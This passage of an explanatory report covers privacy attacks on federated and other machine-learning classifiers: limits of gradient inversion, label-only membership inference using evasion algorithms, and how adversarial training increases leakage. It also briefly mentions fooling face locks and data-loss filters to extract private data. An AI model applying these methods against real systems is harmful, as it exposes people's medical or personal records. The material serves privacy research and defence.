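Reconstructing traffic in these tests was also much easier than it would be during the training that produced the detectors. Chen and colleagues trained each client with batches of 1,000 records when they measured accuracy, but usually tested reconstruction on an update from a single record. They also tried batches of 5 and 10 and report similar evasion results against Kitsune on KDD99.

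Batch size matters because an update contains a fixed number of values, one for each model parameter. The network for KDD99 has about 16,500 parameters. Ten records with 41 features each have 410 unknown values, but 1,000 records have 41,000, more than the update contains. The server could not generally solve for all of them, though it might still recover some records or exploit the repetition in much of the traffic.

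Training for several local steps causes a similar problem for the attacker. *AGIC* (2022) explains that after $T$ steps with batches of size $B$, an attacker has to recover $TB$ records from an update no larger than before. The attacker can simulate the client's steps and compare the resulting models, but this is harder than matching one gradient. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) lists larger batches and more local training among the ways to reduce leakage.

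Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks rely on strong assumptions and become much weaker without them. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) goes further for images, concluding that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct even a single image from modern, well-tuned networks. That conclusion may not apply to a small network that takes 41 numbers as input, where the extraction formula works directly on the first layer. Attacks have also improved. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes some that handle large batches or combine leaks from several rounds.

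Clients can also encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total. Encryption doesn't distort the gradients as FedDef does, but it can be slow. In Chen and colleagues' test, one such method, Paillier encryption, added about 30,400 seconds to training, compared with 200 for FedDef.

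## What evasion reveals about clients' data

In the FedDef study, the server stole traffic records from clients' updates during training, before any evasion took place. Enthoven and Al-Ars's third claim is that evasion itself generally does not violate clients' privacy directly. The wrong answer reveals almost nothing about the training data, but the search for an input that causes it can show whether a particular record was in that data.

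### What an attacker learns from a wrong answer

An attacker usually submits their own input, such as a spam email or a malicious program, and gets back a label for it. Neither the input nor the label contains anyone else's record.

Now suppose the attacker is a client who has the global model $w$, which the other clients' data $D$ helped to train. The client computes gradients on its own input $x$ and produces an adversarial example $x'$. If the client knows nothing about $D$ except what the model contains, a basic theorem called the data processing inequality gives

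$$I(D;\, x') \le I(D;\, w)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The adversarial example can't reveal more about the other clients' data than the model already did. But the model may reveal a lot, and gradient calculations can help extract that information.

An attacker who doesn't have the model learns only from the answers to queries. If there are $C$ possible labels, $q$ answers contain at most $q \log_2 C$ bits. A malware detector that answers "malicious" or "benign" gives at most one bit each time, so the 20 queries allowed per app in the REPLICANT experiments could reveal at most 20 bits. By comparison, an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits.

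Even one bit is enough to reveal whether a person's data was used to train a model, which is what membership inference tries to determine. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. An attacker who has a person's measurements and finds that those measurements were in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

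This attacker must already have the record in question, or something close to it. A spammer who tests only their own emails could learn at most whether one of them was in the training data, which would suggest that a client had received it.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model is often more confident about them than about new ones. Early membership inference attacks relied on the model's confidence scores. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) and work by Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only labels can use an evasion algorithm to measure something close to confidence.

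The reason is clearest in logistic regression, where the confidence in the positive label and the distance to the decision boundary depend on the same sum:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}x+b)}}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{\lvert w^{\top}x+b \rvert}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

In an invented example, the weights are $w = (3, 4)$, whose length is 5, and $b = -5$. Record A, at (1.5, 1.25), has a sum of 4.5, which gives a confidence of 98.9 per cent and a distance of 0.9 from the decision boundary. Record B, at (1, 0.75), has a sum of 1, a confidence of 73.1 per cent and a distance of 0.2.

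The attacker sees the same positive label for both records and runs an evasion algorithm on each. The smallest change that flips the label moves A to (0.96, 0.53) and B to (0.88, 0.59), and the length of each change is that record's distance from the boundary. With a distance threshold of 0.5, the attacker guesses that A was in the training data and B was not. The guess could be wrong, because a new record that is easy to classify may also lie far from the boundary.

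For neural networks, both papers used HopSkipJump, an evasion algorithm that needs only labels. It starts from an input with a different label and repeatedly queries the model to move along the decision boundary towards the record. The attacker also has to choose a distance threshold. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set it using a surrogate model whose training data they knew. Li and Zhang set it using the distances for random images, which were certainly not in the training data.

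### How well the label-only attacks worked

Li and Zhang trained several CIFAR-10 models that overfitted to different degrees, meaning that they did better on their training data than on new data. In the most overfitted one, the average distance was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for others. The attack became more accurate with more queries per image until it levelled off at about 2,500, but 131 were enough for an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

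Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their attacks with a trivial one that makes a single query and guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. When half the tested records are training records, the accuracy of this "gap attack" is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

On CIFAR-100, the gap attack was right 83.5 per cent of the time, the boundary distance attack 88.0 per cent, and an attack using confidence scores 88.1 per cent. Labels were almost as informative as scores. But the gap attack's accuracy implies that the model did 67 percentage points better on its training images than on new ones. On MNIST, where the gap was only about six points, the boundary distance attack was right 57.8 per cent of the time.

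Hiding or distorting the confidence scores gives little protection. MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores but not the labels, reduced the accuracy of a score-based attack on Texas hospital records from 84.0 per cent to 50.0, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy of a label-only attack, which measured how much random noise could be added to each record before the model changed its label, remained at 80.3 per cent.

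*Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps an evasion algorithm takes instead of measuring an image's distance to the boundary. Training images usually needed more steps than other images. On CIFAR-100, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across four networks, about the same as for the better score-based methods. Xue and colleagues describe training images as closer to the boundary, the opposite of what Li and Zhang measured. In their plot, images at similar distances need very different numbers of steps, so they consider distance an unreliable sign of membership.

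The average accuracy of these attacks overstates the danger to most people. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and is right 88 per cent of the time about both members and non-members. The attacker identifies 88 members but also wrongly flags 1,188 other people, so only 7 per cent of those flagged were in the data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging no more than about 0.1 per cent of non-members. Most earlier attacks did badly on this test, and *OSLO* (2024) reports the same weakness in label-only attacks.

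*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that records far from the centre of their class are especially vulnerable to membership inference, even in models that do not overfit. A patient with a rare combination of symptoms could have such a record.

### Why adversarial training can make membership easier to infer

Adversarial training is meant to push the decision boundary away from inputs, but it can do so only for the training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested how this affects privacy. One attack used the model's confidence in the original image, and the other used its confidence in the image after altering it with PGD. The table shows the accuracy of the better attack in each case. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

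| Dataset | Ordinary model | Model adversarially trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% |

Song and colleagues give two reasons. First, robustness carries over poorly to new data. Under PGD, the hardened CIFAR-10 model classified 96 per cent of its training images correctly but only 47 per cent of new ones. Second, each training record has more influence on a hardened model, because the model learns to give the same answer throughout a small region around that record. When they removed individual images and retrained, the hardened model's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary model's did.

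The first reason explains nearly all the result on two datasets. Putting the accuracies under PGD into the gap attack's formula gives 74.7 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent for Fashion-MNIST. An attacker could therefore do almost as well as Song and colleagues by trying to evade the model with each record and guessing that the record was in the training data if the attempt failed. This would not work on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, because PGD succeeded on every image, whether or not it was in the training data.

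Stronger hardening generally made models leak more about their training data. On CIFAR-10, membership inference accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent with a training budget of 2/255 to 75.7 per cent with 8/255. The exceptions were models that did not fit their training data well. On Fashion-MNIST, inference was at most 52.7 per cent accurate against models trained with three methods that guarantee robustness, and these models misclassified at least a tenth of their own training images.

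Two studies from 2026 found a similar conflict in model inversion, an attack that uses a model's parameters to generate recognisable faces of the people it was trained on. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) reversed adversarial training so that a network relied more on patterns that people can't see. This cut the share of successful reconstructions from 84 to 6.5 per cent but made the network easier to evade. Three existing privacy defences had the same side effect.

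Some other defences seemed to avoid this trade-off between privacy and robustness, and adversarially trained models leaked less than it predicted. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) suspected that the attacks had been too weak. They changed the attacks' loss function and took larger steps, which raised the success rate against one defence from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent. With the stronger attacks, leakage followed robustness much more closely across 13 kinds of model.

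The measurement also depends on how researchers decide whether a face is recognisable. For one adversarially trained network, a standard face classifier recognised the right person in 43 per cent of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier did so in 90 per cent of the same images. Smith and colleagues treat neither as the correct figure.

### Evidence from federated models

Neither of the 2026 studies used federated learning, but both assume an attacker who has the model's parameters, as a client normally does.

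The closest federated test is in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022), which studies gradient leakage, in which a malicious server reconstructs images from a client's update. Adversarial training made the reconstruction easier. In the last layer, an image contributes to the gradient for its correct label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that label. An ordinary image with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of 0.01 and is hard to distinguish from the rest of the batch, while an adversarial version with $p = 0.3$ has a weight of 0.7 and is much easier to distinguish.

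With batches of 256 images, the server recovered the internal features of about 3,500 of 5,000 images almost perfectly from a hardened network, compared with fewer than 1,000 from an ordinary one. It then used such features to rebuild the images. The researchers counted the best of five attempts per image and assumed that each client takes only one local step. The method also needs every image in the batch to have a different label. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes, about 77 per cent would have a unique label, but a client with only a few classes would be harder to attack.

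Ordinary federated models are also vulnerable to membership inference. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) tried to infer whether any of a person's data had been used in training, without needing the exact records. On handwritten characters, a federated model leaked as much as one trained on the pooled data, and both leaked more than models that single organisations had trained alone. One attack tracked the model's loss across training rounds, which a client can do because it receives the model repeatedly. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, reduced the leakage but made the models less accurate.

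In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) used only confidence scores to attack a CIFAR-10 model trained by ten clients. They blurred each image in five stages until it was a single flat colour, and measured how far the model's confidence fell. It fell further for training images. Using this drop to identify them gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 using the original confidence alone.

Changing the method used to enlarge the image lowered the AUC to 0.72, which is hard to explain. The score depends only on the model's confidence in the original image and in the final one, and the final image should be almost the same flat colour whichever method is used.

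Neither Suri nor Zare tested an adversarially trained federated model, so the size of the effect that Song and colleagues found is unknown for federated learning. Song and colleagues' explanation does not depend on where the data are, and the federated models that Zizzo and colleagues hardened also had much lower accuracy under attack than on clean images. Those models' accuracy under attack on their own training data is missing.

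Federated training may at least hide which client a record came from, even if an attacker can tell that the record helped train the global model (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*). When the clients are hospitals, this protects the hospital better than the patient, because being in a study of cancer patients reveals that a person has had cancer, whichever hospital supplied the record.

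Conversely, *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows which records trained a model can design better-targeted evasion attacks. Evasion can also mislead membership inference. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes small changes that make an image look as if it had been in the training data, which could produce false evidence in a privacy audit.

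### Private data behind a fooled lock or filter

Evasion can expose far more when the classifier guards private data. Someone who fools a phone's face lock can read the owner's messages and view their photographs. A data-loss filter scans outgoing emails and files and blocks those that seem to contain confidential information. A hospital employee who disguises a list of patients so that the filter classifies it as harmless can send out the whole list. A phishing email that gets past a filter may lead its reader to hand over a password.

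In each case the attacker gets private data from the phone, the file server or the victim, and learns nothing from the model about its training. The victim need not have been a client. A centrally trained lock or filter would expose the same data if it made the same mistake.

Federated learning connects the two kinds of breach in one way. It leaves the training records on the clients' devices, so an attacker who gets past a client's face lock or malware detector may find the records that the client withheld from the server.

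### What "directly" has to mean

According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), people expect federated learning to prevent servers, other clients and outsiders from inferring any private information about a client's local training data. By this standard, membership inference is a breach even though it reveals only whether a record was in that data.

The claim that evasion does not violate privacy directly is therefore true in the sense that the misclassification itself discloses no client's training data. Attackers can still use the evasion algorithms HopSkipJump and PGD to learn about those data. The claim also does not cover what an attacker finds after unlocking a phone.

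Enthoven and Al-Ars probably intended the first meaning, since they sort attacks by goal and put membership inference in a separate category. The same run of HopSkipJump is evasion if the attacker wants the altered image, and membership inference if the attacker wants to know how much the image had to change before the model labeled it differently. A company's query logs would contain the same queries in both cases.
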